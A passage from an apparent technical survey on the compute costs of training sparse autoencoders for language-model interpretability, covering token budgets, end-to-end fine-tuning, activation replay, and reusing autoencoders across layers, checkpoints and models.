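To find the active latents on a new token, an SAE multiplies by its encoder once, while matching pursuit multiplies by the dictionary once per active latent. On GPT-2 small, with 24,576 dictionary vectors and an L0 of 32, matching pursuit takes about 1.2 billion FLOPs per token, nearly five times as many as running the model itself.

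Heavy use can therefore cancel the compute saved in training. Including the passes through GPT-2 small, a TopK SAE of the same width trained on 500 million tokens with sparse kernels needs about 8.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to train, and the dictionary needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁵. After about 70 million tokens of use, the dictionary has taken more compute in total than the SAE. For the Llama 70B dictionary at an L0 of 40, the totals are equal after about 3 billion tokens, because an SAE would have needed so many more passes through the language model.

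A program can avoid most of the repeated multiplications by storing the overlaps between every pair of vectors in advance. Subtracting a vector changes every inner product by an amount that depends only on that vector's strength and its overlap with the others, so the program needs just one full multiplication per token. This shortcut is standard for matching pursuit, but Leask and colleagues' published algorithm doesn't use it. At 32-bit precision, the overlaps take up about 2.4 gigabytes for 24,576 vectors and 69 gigabytes for 131,072, so the shortcut suits small dictionaries best.

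Even with stored overlaps, matching pursuit can't compute a few latents without the rest, as an SAE with a threshold can in Tillman and Mossing's classifiers, because each latent it picks depends on the whole dictionary. An SAE is therefore probably better for a monitor that runs on every conversation, however long it takes to train.

The method is more attractive when a researcher needs many dictionaries and will use each one only briefly. Leask and colleagues compared layers across five separately trained copies of GPT-2 small by measuring how many selected tokens their dictionaries had in common. This matched corresponding layers correctly 88% of the time, compared with 69% for a standard similarity measure. The comparison needs 60 dictionaries, one for each of the 12 layers in each copy. At 8 minutes each, they take 8 hours to build, while 60 SAEs would take between 120 and 480 hours.

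## Fewer training tokens and shorter schedules

Leask and colleagues needed only about a million tokens because their dictionary vectors are copies of activations. Researchers who train SAEs by gradient descent have used far more, from a few hundred million tokens to 40 billion. Halving the number of tokens halves the compute for both the SAE and the language model, whereas a more efficient architecture reduces only the SAE's share. It is hard to decide how many tokens are enough.

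### The best error for the compute, or convergence

Gao and colleagues trained some SAEs to reach the lowest reconstruction error possible with a given amount of compute, which means stopping while the error is still falling. They trained others to convergence, until more tokens barely reduced the error.

When SAEs were trained on GPT-4 to reach the lowest error for a given amount of compute, that error followed a power law, except for the smallest SAEs. But Gao and colleagues call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs, because people want an SAE for its latents, and a wider SAE can reach a lower error without having better ones. Lower loss is the goal for language models because people mostly want them for their predictions. Training to convergence shows the lowest error each width can reach, but ignores compute. Gao and colleagues would ideally choose a training budget between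 these two.

Koriagin and colleagues' results for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B show how much the choice matters. The three SAEs below used similar SAE compute by the 12Md count. The fourth column adds the compute to produce a fresh activation for every training token.

| Width | Training tokens | SAE compute, 10¹⁸ FLOPs | Total compute, 10¹⁸ FLOPs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1.28 billion | 1.0 | 11.3 | 0.653 |
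| 32,768 | 640 million | 1.0 | 6.2 | 0.680 |
| 131,072 | 128 million | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.673 |

The narrowest SAE did worst, although it had almost converged. The widest was far from convergence, since it reached 0.720 when trained on ten times as many tokens, but it still beat the narrowest with a sixth of the total compute.

The compute needed to train an SAE to convergence grows quickly with its width, M. The number of tokens needed grows as M^0.65 on GPT-4, as mentioned earlier, and as about M^0.6 on GPT-2 small. The arithmetic per token is proportional to M, so the SAE's total compute grows as M^1.65 or M^1.6, and roughly triples with each doubling of the width. On GPT-4, going from 131,072 latents to 16 million takes about 23 times as many tokens and 3,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens, but didn't have enough compute to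 reach convergence.

The number of training tokens grows more slowly than width, so at a fixed k the average latent fires on about 22% fewer tokens each time the width doubles. This trend can't continue forever because, as Gao and colleagues point out, each latent would eventually get almost no training signal. The number of tokens also depends on the layer, and early layers of GPT-2 small took noticeably longer to converge.

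### Learning rate, decay and batch size

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the largest learning rate that worked fell as 1/√M, where M is the SAE's width, so quadrupling the width halves the rate. The best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget, so a rate tuned on short runs will probably be too high for a long one.

Gao and colleagues kept the learning rate constant because lowering it during training didn't consistently reduce the number of tokens needed to converge. They still thought better schedules could help, and noticed that lowering the rate tended to reduce the number of dead latents. Later teams usually lower it. Koriagin and colleagues reduce it almost to zero along a cosine curve, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* starts reducing it after 80% of training. Neither paper compares its schedule with a constant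 rate.

Earlier work used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, while Gao and colleagues mostly used 131,072 to spread the work over many GPUs. With well-chosen settings, batch size hardly changed the error at convergence, but it greatly affected the lowest error achievable with a fixed compute budget. One likely reason is that larger batches mean fewer updates for the same number of tokens. A run on 200 million tokens makes about 49,000 updates with batches of 4,096, but only about 1,500 with batches of 131,072. Very large batches are therefore better suited to long runs on many GPUs than to short runs.

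### Token budgets since the GPT-4 autoencoder

Most papers that compare SAE designs now use a few hundred million tokens. Kurochkin and colleagues used 250 million for their main comparison, and Bussmann and colleagues used 500 million for their Matryoshka SAEs. Public suites of SAEs use billions of tokens. He and colleagues trained on 5 billion for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 billion for Qwen3-4B and 9 billion for Qwen3-8B. EleutherAI's SAEs for two small Pythia models were trained on 8.2 billion, according to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*.

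He et al. trained SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B at widths of 16,000 and 65,000 with the same budget. According to Gao et al.'s exponents, the wider SAEs need 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens to converge.

Short runs have become very cheap. One SAEBench author estimates that it costs about a dollar to train six SAEs of different sparsities on Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,000 latents, for 200 million tokens, including producing the activations. By the counts used above, this takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or around 45 minutes on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed, so the estimate is plausible. The same author considers this scale large enough to test ideas such as BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

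### What a short run misses

Narrow SAEs lose little reconstruction quality when trained on fewer tokens. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiments, training on 1.28 billion tokens instead of 128 million reduced the unexplained variance by 4% at a width of 16,384 and by 14% at 131,072.

*Diminishing Returns* tests much smaller budgets, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with SAEs of the same width and sparsity trained on 500 million. The table shows the results for a BatchTopK SAE with about 65,000 latents and k = 80 on Gemma 2 2B.

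| Activations | Loss recovered | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.980 | 0.10 |
| 50 million | 0.987 | 0.12 |
| 500 million | 0.990 | 0.25 |

The share of the loss that the SAE fails to recover is twice as large with 5 million activations as with 500 million, although the differences in loss recovered are small in absolute terms. More data made absorption worse here and didn't consistently make latents easier to explain.

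The individual features changed much more. The researchers paired each latent with one in the SAE trained on 500 million activations, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both methods chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features were shared after 5 million activations, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. In a ReLU SAE, one latent that responded to medical words after 5 million activations had a partner in the longer run that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

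Some of the other 71% might also differ between two full-length runs, because SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. But the steady rise suggests that short runs are a poor basis for claims about particular latents.

These experiments don't quite show what happens when training stops early. The researchers kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations that the language model produced, so they saved no forward passes, and their samples were more varied than the same number of consecutive tokens. It's also unclear whether the smaller runs made fewer updates, because the paper describes both a fixed number of training steps and a single use of each activation, which conflict if the batch size stays the same.

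Choosing activations for variety instead of at random made reconstruction worse but improved automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons. For a BatchTopK SAE with 16,000 latents trained on 5 million activations, loss recovered was 0.951 with varied activations and 0.979 with random ones.

Rare features are the most obvious casualty of a small budget. If a feature appears on a share p of tokens and the tokens are independent, the chance that it never appears among U of them is

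(1 − p)^U

A feature that appears once per 100 million tokens will appear twice on average in a 200-million-token run, and has a 13% chance of not appearing at all. In 40 billion tokens, it will appear about 400 times. Real tokens aren't independent. A rare topic may come up repeatedly in one document and nowhere else, which makes a small sample even more likely to miss it.

Short runs can also leave more dead latents. In Gao and colleagues' tests with AuxK or tied initialisation, the number of dead latents jumped early in training and then generally fell. AuxK usually counts a latent as dead only after it has not activated for 10 million tokens, so a run on 5 million tokens would end before AuxK could revive any.

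Gao and colleagues also used 61 classification tasks to track whether individual latents matched known concepts, such as the sentiment or language of a text. In the 16-million-latent SAE, these features started to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training. Narrower SAEs probably develop them sooner. If the starting point depends on width in the same way as convergence does, an SAE with 131,072 latents would start to develop them at about 430 million tokens. This is a guess from one noisy measure, but many research runs use fewer tokens than that.

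Changing the encoder might reduce the training an SAE needs. The SAE in *Size Doesn't Matter* scores latents using only the direction of the activation. At layer 9 of Qwen3-8B, it explained as much variance after 50 million tokens as a standard SAE did after 500 million, though the advantage was smaller at deeper layers. Switch SAEs also needed fewer steps, but partly because they had more latents.

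### Training through the language model

An ordinary SAE learns only to copy the activation, so it treats a harmless error and a damaging one of the same size alike. End-to-end training also penalises errors that change the language model's predictions:

1. Run the language model normally and record its probabilities for the next token.
2. Put the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation and run the remaining layers again.
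3. Measure how far the new probabilities are from the original ones, using a quantity called the KL divergence.
4. Send the gradient of this difference back through the frozen layers and update only the SAE.

End-to-end training takes much more language-model compute per token than ordinary SAE training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, counts two forward passes and a backward pass as four times the compute of one forward pass. An ordinary SAE in the middle of the model needs only half a forward pass, which doubles the ratio to eight. If six ordinary SAEs share their activations while each end-to-end SAE needs its own passes, the ratio rises to 48.

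The factor of 48 covers only the language model's compute. For six SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, including the SAEs' compute lowers the overall ratio to about ten. A careful implementation could also halve the language model's compute, because the second forward pass and the backward pass only need the layers above the SAE, and frozen layers need no weight gradients.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, timed both kinds of training on one A100, using a billion tokens:

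| Language model | Ordinary SAE, hours | End-to-end SAE, hours | KL divergence, ordinary | KL divergence, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 2.1 | 8.4 | 0.088 | 0.049 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.8 | 24.8 | 0.086 | 0.048 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.2 | 50.0 | 0.083 | 0.046 |

End-to-end training cut the KL divergence by about 45% on all three models, but took four to six times as long. Karvonen's method of counting compute also predicts that end-to-end training needs about six times as much compute for a single SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B.

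### A short fine-tune at the end

Karvonen found that most of the training doesn't need to be end-to-end. An SAE can train in the ordinary way for 475 million tokens and switch to the combined loss for the last 25 million:

loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

The KL divergence and the squared error can differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer. Karvonen therefore resets α for every batch to the squared error divided by the KL divergence, which makes the two loss terms equal. The total stays on the scale of the original loss, so a sparsity penalty tuned for ordinary training keeps roughly the right strength. Lowering the learning rate to zero during the fine-tune was important for the best results.

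In Karvonen's experiments, fine-tuning the SAEs reduced the delta loss by 20% to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents, the fine-tuned SAEs matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160. At k = 20 they did worse and hadn't finished converging. Training took about half as long as full end-to-end training, even though Karvonen ran the whole language model during the ordinary training phase instead of stopping at the SAE's layer.

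By the FLOP counts above, and with early stopping, full end-to-end training of one such SAE takes about 4.3 times as much compute as ordinary training followed by the fine-tune. The fine-tune adds about 21% to the compute of ordinary training, which is worthwhile if the goal is to preserve the model's predictions. In the *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* results for the same language model, a TopK SAE needed four times as many latents to reduce delta loss by 26%, and 16 times as many to halve it.

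The fine-tune adds relatively more compute when many SAEs share activations, because each SAE needs its own fine-tuning passes through the language model. For six SAEs, it adds about 45% to the total.

The error that the fine-tune removes seems to be simple. A rank-2 update to the SAE's weights, which adds very few trainable parameters, gave more than half of the improvement. Fine-tuning the language model around the SAE instead also helped, but combining such methods added little.

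It's less clear that fine-tuning improves the features. Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs got better at detecting known concepts with single latents but worse at removing spurious correlations. TopK SAEs changed less, improving on some tests and declining on others. SAEs trained end-to-end throughout scored clearly lower on several of these tests, including absorption, even though they preserved predictions about as well. Karvonen suspects that this is partly because their training data is correlated, since end-to-end training has to process whole passages in order and can't shuffle activations from different texts. The fine-tune has the same restriction, but only for the last 5% of the tokens.

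### Sharing and replaying activations

Ordinary SAEs can share activations by training together on each new batch or by training on saved activations. Training together needs no storage. For the six small SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, sharing one pass through the model cuts total compute from about 18.3 billion FLOPs per token to 5.3 billion, a factor of 3.4. But all six have to fit in memory, and the researcher has to choose their settings in advance. Saving the activations removes both constraints, but takes about 0.9 terabytes for 200 million tokens at 16-bit precision.

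Storage normally grows with the token budget, unless the SAE trains on the same activations more than once. Gao and colleagues trained their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small with eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. Koriagin and colleagues tested the limits of this reuse in 96 runs, with four widths, three token budgets and up to 128 passes.

The table shows the smallest set of activations that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance at a budget of 1.28 billion tokens. Storing every activation would take 9.54 TiB. The last column compares the compute required with that of producing a new activation for every token, using the researchers' formula for a single SAE with dense arithmetic.

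| Width | Activations stored | Passes | Storage, TiB | Compute reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 20 million | 64 | 0.15 | 9.5 |
| 32,768 | 40 million | 32 | 0.30 | 5.2 |
| 65,536 | 80 million | 16 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 131,072 | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 | 1.9 |

Replay saves only the language model's compute, so it helps narrow SAEs most. Sparse kernels would raise the savings factor for the widest SAE to as much as 4.4. These figures are based on arithmetic counts because Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running time. A slow disk could cancel some of the benefit.

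Repeated activations gradually lose their value. Koriagin and colleagues describe this by converting U stored activations, each replayed R times after its first use, into an equivalent number of new ones:

N_eff = U [1 + R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

R* sets how quickly repeated activations lose value. Their fitted value is about 24 for 16,384 latents and 8 for 131,072, so wide SAEs benefit less from repetition. By this formula, using 20 million activations 64 times is equivalent to using about 465 million new ones for the narrowest SAE. That is far fewer than the 1.28 billion total uses, but by then extra data hardly improves an SAE this narrow.

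Reusing a very small set of activations worsens reconstruction. With a budget of 128 million tokens and 16,384 latents, training on the same 1 million activations 128 times gave an explained variance of 0.580, compared with 0.639 when every activation was new.

Plain TopK and JumpReLU SAEs needed 40 million activations in a test at width 32,768, the same number as BatchTopK. Training on mathematical text took 80 million. The number required also depends on how much loss the researcher accepts, and halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubled that number at three of the four widths. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences could be noise.

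Other measures, including absorption and automated interpretability, didn't drop sharply at the recommended sizes, but none specifically tests rare features, for which replay is riskiest. A feature that appears once in 100 million tokens has only an 18% chance of appearing in a set of 20 million, and if it's missing, replaying the set 64 times can't add it. The same feature would appear about 13 times in 1.28 billion new tokens. Explained variance would barely change if the feature were missing, so a researcher looking for rare concepts needs a set larger than the recommended sizes.

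## Reusing trained autoencoders across layers, checkpoints and models

Training every SAE in a suite like Gemma Scope 2 from random values would mean learning many of the same features again for each layer and model. Researchers can avoid some of this repetition by applying a trained SAE unchanged to another layer or model, starting a new training run from it, or training one SAE for several layers at once. Applying an SAE unchanged requires no further training, but its dictionary can't adapt to the new activations.

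### One autoencoder for several layers

Because the residual stream is a running sum, its activations are similar at neighbouring layers. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, build on an earlier study which found that SAEs transfer between layers of the same model, both forwards and backwards. Reconstruction got worse as the layers got further apart. The new method therefore trains one SAE for each group of similar layers. It measures similarity by the angle between two layers' activations x and y for the same token:

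distance = (1/π) arccos(x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖))

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. The method then has four steps:

1. Average this distance over 10 million tokens for every pair of layers.
2. Start with each layer in its own group, and keep merging the two groups whose most distant members are closest together.
3. Find the largest distance within each group and average it over the groups. Choose the smallest number of groups that keeps this average below 0.2.
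4. Train one SAE per group, taking each activation from a randomly chosen layer in the group.

Ghilardi and colleagues tested this on the residual streams of three Pythia models, with k = 128 and 1 billion activations per SAE. The compute figures are in units of 10¹⁸ FLOPs and include running the language model once.

| Language model | Layers grouped | Groups | Compute, one SAE per layer | Compute, one SAE per group | Saving |
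|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.77 | 42.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 23 | 9 | 4.73 | 2.21 | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 15 | 6 | 12.48 | 5.77 | 53.7% |

The last layer behaves differently and needs its own SAE, so a full suite for Pythia-160M takes seven SAEs instead of 12. With sparse kernels, the compute saving on Pythia-1B would fall to about a third, because running the language model would make up more of the total compute.

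Grouping raised the unexplained variance by about 0.015 on all three models. On Pythia-160M, it rose from roughly 0.093 to 0.108, a 16% increase. The language model's prediction loss increased by about 6.0% with grouping and 5.4% without it.

A researcher could also save compute by training a narrower SAE for every layer. At equal compute, the grouped SAEs left 3% to 6% less variance unexplained than the narrower SAEs, and their increase in prediction loss was 16% to 21% smaller. Groups of equal size explained only about as much variance as the narrower SAEs, so the choice of groups matters for reconstruction. It matters less for prediction, where equal groups did almost as well on the two larger models and better on Pythia-160M.

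Each grouped SAE trained on the same number of activations as a single-layer SAE, so each of the four layers in Pythia-1B's largest group supplied only about 250 million activations. Longer training might narrow the quality gap, but it would reduce the compute saved.

Grouping also leaves about half as many latents to explain, and they scored about as well as those of ordinary SAEs on automated tests of interpretability. Most latents were most active at one layer and less active at its neighbours. The method is probably less suited to attention and MLP outputs, which aren't running sums and may differ more between layers.

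### From base models to chat models

Developers usually turn a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested whether the base model's SAE still works on the chat model. For three pairs of models, they trained an SAE on each model, using a middle layer and general text, and then ran both SAEs on the chat model.

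| Chat model | SAE trained on | L0 | Explained variance | Delta loss, general text | Delta loss, chat responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Chat model | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Base model | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Chat model | 27 | 76.1% | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Base model | 18 | 59.2% | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 1 2B IT | Chat model | 60 | 79.1% | 0.06 | 0.40 |
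| Gemma 1 2B IT | Base model | 219 | −1,499% | 6.99 | 19.13 |

(L0 and explained variance are for general text.)

Kissane and colleagues conclude that SAEs transfer surprisingly well on Mistral and Qwen. The delta loss results support this, but the base SAE left 27% more variance unexplained on Mistral and 71% more on Qwen.

The Qwen result on general text also looks too good, since the base SAE has a lower delta loss than the chat model's own SAE. Fine-tuning had made Qwen worse at predicting general text, and the base SAE may partly undo this by making the activations more like the base model's. That would lower the loss without describing the chat model any better. On the chat model's own responses, the base SAE did worse.

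On Gemma 1 2B, the base SAE reconstructed activations far worse than always predicting the mean activation would. Fine-tuning had changed this model's weights by an unusually large amount.

The figures above also exclude activations with very large norms, mostly on the beginning-of-sequence token and line breaks. These activations occur on under 1% of tokens, but the base SAE reconstructs them so badly that including them lowers its explained variance on Mistral from 60.9% to 32.2%.

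A short fine-tune fixed most of this. Kissane and colleagues continued training the Mistral base SAE on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, compared with 800 million for the chat SAE they trained from scratch. The fine-tuned SAE explained 65.4% of the variance with an L0 of 86, compared with 69.4% and an L0 of 101 for the SAE trained from scratch. The delta loss was 0.11 for the fine-tuned SAE and 0.08 for the SAE trained from scratch.

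Fine-tuning used 160 times fewer tokens but made only ten times fewer updates, because its batches were much smaller. Producing SAEs for both models this way would take about 805 million tokens instead of 1.6 billion. The researchers hadn't tuned the settings for this run, so better results may be possible. They didn't check whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable as the others.

Lieberum and colleagues ran a similar check for Gemma Scope. They trained SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and compared them with the base SAEs on 1,024 chat responses. The base SAEs raised prediction loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but they explained less of the variance. The transfer failure seen in Gemma 1 therefore doesn't recur in Gemma 2.

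For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started every chat-model SAE from the matching base-model SAE and fine-tuned it on the chat model's responses to real users' prompts. They report that this sped up convergence, without saying by how much, and made the two sets directly comparable.

### Checking whether an autoencoder will transfer

Before reusing an SAE on another model, a researcher can compare the two models' activations on the same text. Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, comparing Mistral-7B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics, and Gemma 1 2B with a version fine-tuned on Python code.

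| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 1 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Explained variance, base to fine-tuned | 0.68 to 0.58 | 0.97 to −10.27 |
| Delta loss, base to fine-tuned | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.51 to 4.21 |
| Average correlation of a latent's activity in the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

The similarity check takes very little compute and was correct both times, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a cutoff. The Gemma version had also gone through two rounds of fine-tuning, since it started from the chat model. Even in Gemma, about 10% of the sampled latents had a correlation above 0.8, so a few features may survive when the SAE as a whole fails.

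All these tests used the general text that the SAEs had trained on. The models may differ more on mathematics and code, where people would use them.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) tests whether existing SAEs can be reused after a model is compressed. It compares them with SAEs trained from scratch on pruned versions of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. It also prunes the existing SAEs, removing at least 25% of their weights, after which their reconstruction loss is comparable to that of SAEs trained on the pruned models.

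### Following a model through pretraining

Reuse could save even more compute for someone studying how features form during pretraining. They need an SAE for each of many checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights), and these SAEs can't share forward passes because each checkpoint produces different activations.

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents SAE-Track, a method that starts each SAE from the one trained on the previous checkpoint. Its example on Pythia-410M uses 300 million tokens to train the first SAE, 5 million for each of the next four, and 15 million for each one after that. Across 57 checkpoints, this comes to about 1.1 billion tokens. Training every SAE on 300 million tokens would take about 17 billion, all of which the language model would have to process.

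The justification offered for this is a proof that activations change only slightly in each training step if the learning rate is small enough. The proof gives limited support, because the later checkpoints in the schedule are 5,000 steps apart and small changes can add up. The better evidence is a direct comparison at the final checkpoint, where the inherited SAE behaved much like one trained in the usual way.

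An inherited latent doesn't always keep its meaning. At the first checkpoint, one latent fired on the word "firm" whether it meant a company or meant solid or resolute. By the last checkpoint, it fired only when the word meant a company. Other latents switched to firing on unrelated words. Researchers therefore can't label the latents once and reuse the labels for every checkpoint.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate SAE for every checkpoint and layer instead of reusing earlier ones, which avoids any influence from them. It then matches latents from neighbouring checkpoints by how similarly they fire, and accepts a match only if the similarity is at least 0.5. But separately trained SAEs differ even on the same activations, so an unmatched latent doesn't necessarily mean that the language model has lost the feature.

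*Learning to Read Out* (2026) trains SAEs on Pythia-160M's unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's output into a score for each possible next token. The final checkpoint's SAE failed when applied unchanged to early checkpoints. Separate SAEs for 32 checkpoints worked, but needed many more active latents. A shared dictionary stayed sparse and kept the same latent numbering at every checkpoint, but it was much larger because each checkpoint needed its own encoder and decoder weights.

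### Stitching a small model to a larger one

Models of different sizes have activation vectors of different lengths, so an SAE for one can't run directly on the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, solve this with two learned maps. One turns the small model's activation a into an estimate of the large model's activation b for the same token, and the other does the reverse:

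up(a) = P_up a + b_up

down(b) = P_down b + b_down

These are affine maps, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by adding a fixed vector. The researchers train both together on four errors:

loss = ‖up(a) − b‖² + ‖down(b) − a‖² + ‖down(up(a)) − a‖² + ‖up(down(b)) − b‖²

The last two terms push the maps to undo each other. To use the small model's SAE on the large model, one could map each activation down, run the SAE and map the reconstruction back up. Since both maps are affine, the whole chain collapses into a new SAE with these weights:

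W_enc′ = W_enc P_down

b_enc′ = W_enc b_down + b_enc

W_dec′ = P_up W_dec

b_dec′ = P_up b_dec + b_up

Here b_dec is the offset that the decoder adds to its output. The new SAE has as many latents as the old one and takes no longer to run than any other SAE of its size.

Without further training, though, it reconstructs poorly:

| From | To | Unexplained variance, original SAE on small model | Unexplained variance, transferred SAE on large model | Delta loss, original | Delta loss, transferred |
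|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Part of the problem is that Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M's have 768. The transferred dictionary vectors all lie in a 512-dimensional subspace of the larger space, so no combination of them can reproduce the part of an activation outside that subspace.

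Further training removes this restriction, and the transferred SAE is a much better starting point than random values. On Pythia-160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% fewer FLOPs than an SAE trained from scratch, even counting the compute used to train the maps. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 but not on Gemma, so they did not measure the saving for the largest pair.

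### What the stitching figure leaves out

The 30% to 50% assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. For a width of about 32,000, Chen and colleagues list these figures for full runs:

| Training run | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| SAE on Pythia-70M | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| SAE on Pythia-160M | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| The two maps | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

Saving 30% to 50% of the second run's compute is a saving of 3.6 to 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, which is less than the first run takes. Training a small SAE only to help train a large one would therefore waste compute. If someone wants both anyway, stitching saves roughly 18% to 30% of the total compute.

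The list gives 4 billion tokens for each SAE, but by the 12Md count, training on that many tokens would take about ten times the FLOPs listed. The maps take about 1% of the larger SAE's compute by the listed figures, and an even smaller share if the token count is right.

The count also leaves out producing the activations. Training the maps requires running both models over the same text, about 92 million tokens for the Pythia pair. The larger model's activations can be reused to train its SAE, and an SAE that finishes training sooner needs fewer of them, so counting this step might not make stitching look worse.

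The method doesn't pay off for narrow SAEs, where training the maps takes more compute than the better starting point saves. The advantage may also shrink in long runs. Chen and colleagues fitted curves of the form

error = A × C^(−β)

where C is the training compute. On Pythia, β was 0.16 from scratch and 0.14 with stitching, and on GPT-2 it was 0.15 and 0.10. The error therefore falls faster in runs from scratch, which would eventually catch up if the trend continued. The fits are rough, so they don't show reliably when that would happen.

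Dead latents also transfer, and the SAEs that started from a stitch ended up with more of them. The researchers trained without AuxK to make FLOPs easier to count. Adding it might fix the problem, but they didn't test this.

### What an inherited dictionary can miss

If fine-tuning gives a model a new feature, an unchanged SAE has no latent for it. The feature either ends up in the reconstruction error or makes several loosely related latents fire. Ordinary quality measures would hardly change. For example, if the new feature appears on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 5% of the variance on those tokens, missing it completely lowers explained variance by only 0.005 percentage points.

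The tests on chat models fit this concern. Base SAEs did better on prediction loss than on explained variance. To explain this, Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may mostly change how strongly a model uses existing features, while adding some chat-specific ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. A researcher studying fine-tuning would want to find those new features.

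*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies Gemma Scope 2 SAEs unchanged to versions of Gemma 3 1B fine-tuned on four tasks. It argues that any change in the latents must come from the language model, because the SAE stays the same. This is an advantage over training a new SAE. But the method can only show which known features fine-tuning disrupted, and can't rule out new ones.

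The same limit applies to *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024). They trained an SAE on the original CLIP image model and used it to study versions adapted to new classification tasks. They conclude that most of the improvement from adaptation comes from linking existing concepts to the new classes. This is plausible, since the adaptation methods add a few trainable tokens and leave CLIP's weights unchanged. But using an SAE trained only on the original model biases the study towards this conclusion, because the SAE can detect only concepts that the original model already had.

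Stitching starts with a similar gap. Chen and colleagues found that features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, and a small model's SAE would lack features for those.

Continued training lets an SAE learn new features, but a short run may include too few examples of them. A feature that appears once per million tokens would appear about five times in Kissane and colleagues' fine-tune and 800 times in their full run. They also fine-tuned on general text, where features specific to conversations are probably rare. McDougall and colleagues trained on chat responses, which are better suited to finding those features.

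New features also need free latents. A 5-million-token run may be too short for AuxK to revive dead latents, unless the count of tokens since each latent last fired carries over from earlier training. Xu, Huang and colleagues worried that early features would leave no room in the dictionary for later ones, so they also ran SAE-Track backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first. They concluded that the order of training didn't cause the features' gradual convergence.

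The alternative is to train one dictionary on both models from the start. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) does this with crosscoders, which give each latent separate dictionary vectors for the base model and the chat model. A latent can then represent a concept that only one model uses, although, as the title indicates, sparsity training can introduce artefacts. By the dense count, a training step takes about twice as much arithmetic as for an ordinary SAE of the same width, and both language models must process every token. Finding new features this way therefore loses the compute savings of inheriting a dictionary.

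## Hyperparameter sweeps and failed runs

A trained SAE comes with settings that somebody has already searched for, and anyone who trains a new one may have to repeat the search. Most of the savings described so far leave this out, because they compare one finished run with another. A research group pays for every run, including the ones that tested a learning rate, missed the target L0 or crashed. What matters to the group is the cost per SAE that it ends up using:

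cost per SAE used = (c × n + F) / u

Here c is the cost of a complete run, n is the number of complete runs, F is the total cost of failed runs, and u is the number of SAEs someone uses.

Suppose method A takes 10 GPU-hours per run and method B takes 13. With A, the researcher tries five sparsity penalties at two learning rates each, and one additional run diverges halfway. With B, the researcher sets L0 directly and compares only two learning rates.

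| | Complete runs | Failed runs, GPU-hours | SAEs used | GPU-hours per SAE used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one L0 wanted | 10 | 5 | 1 | 105 |
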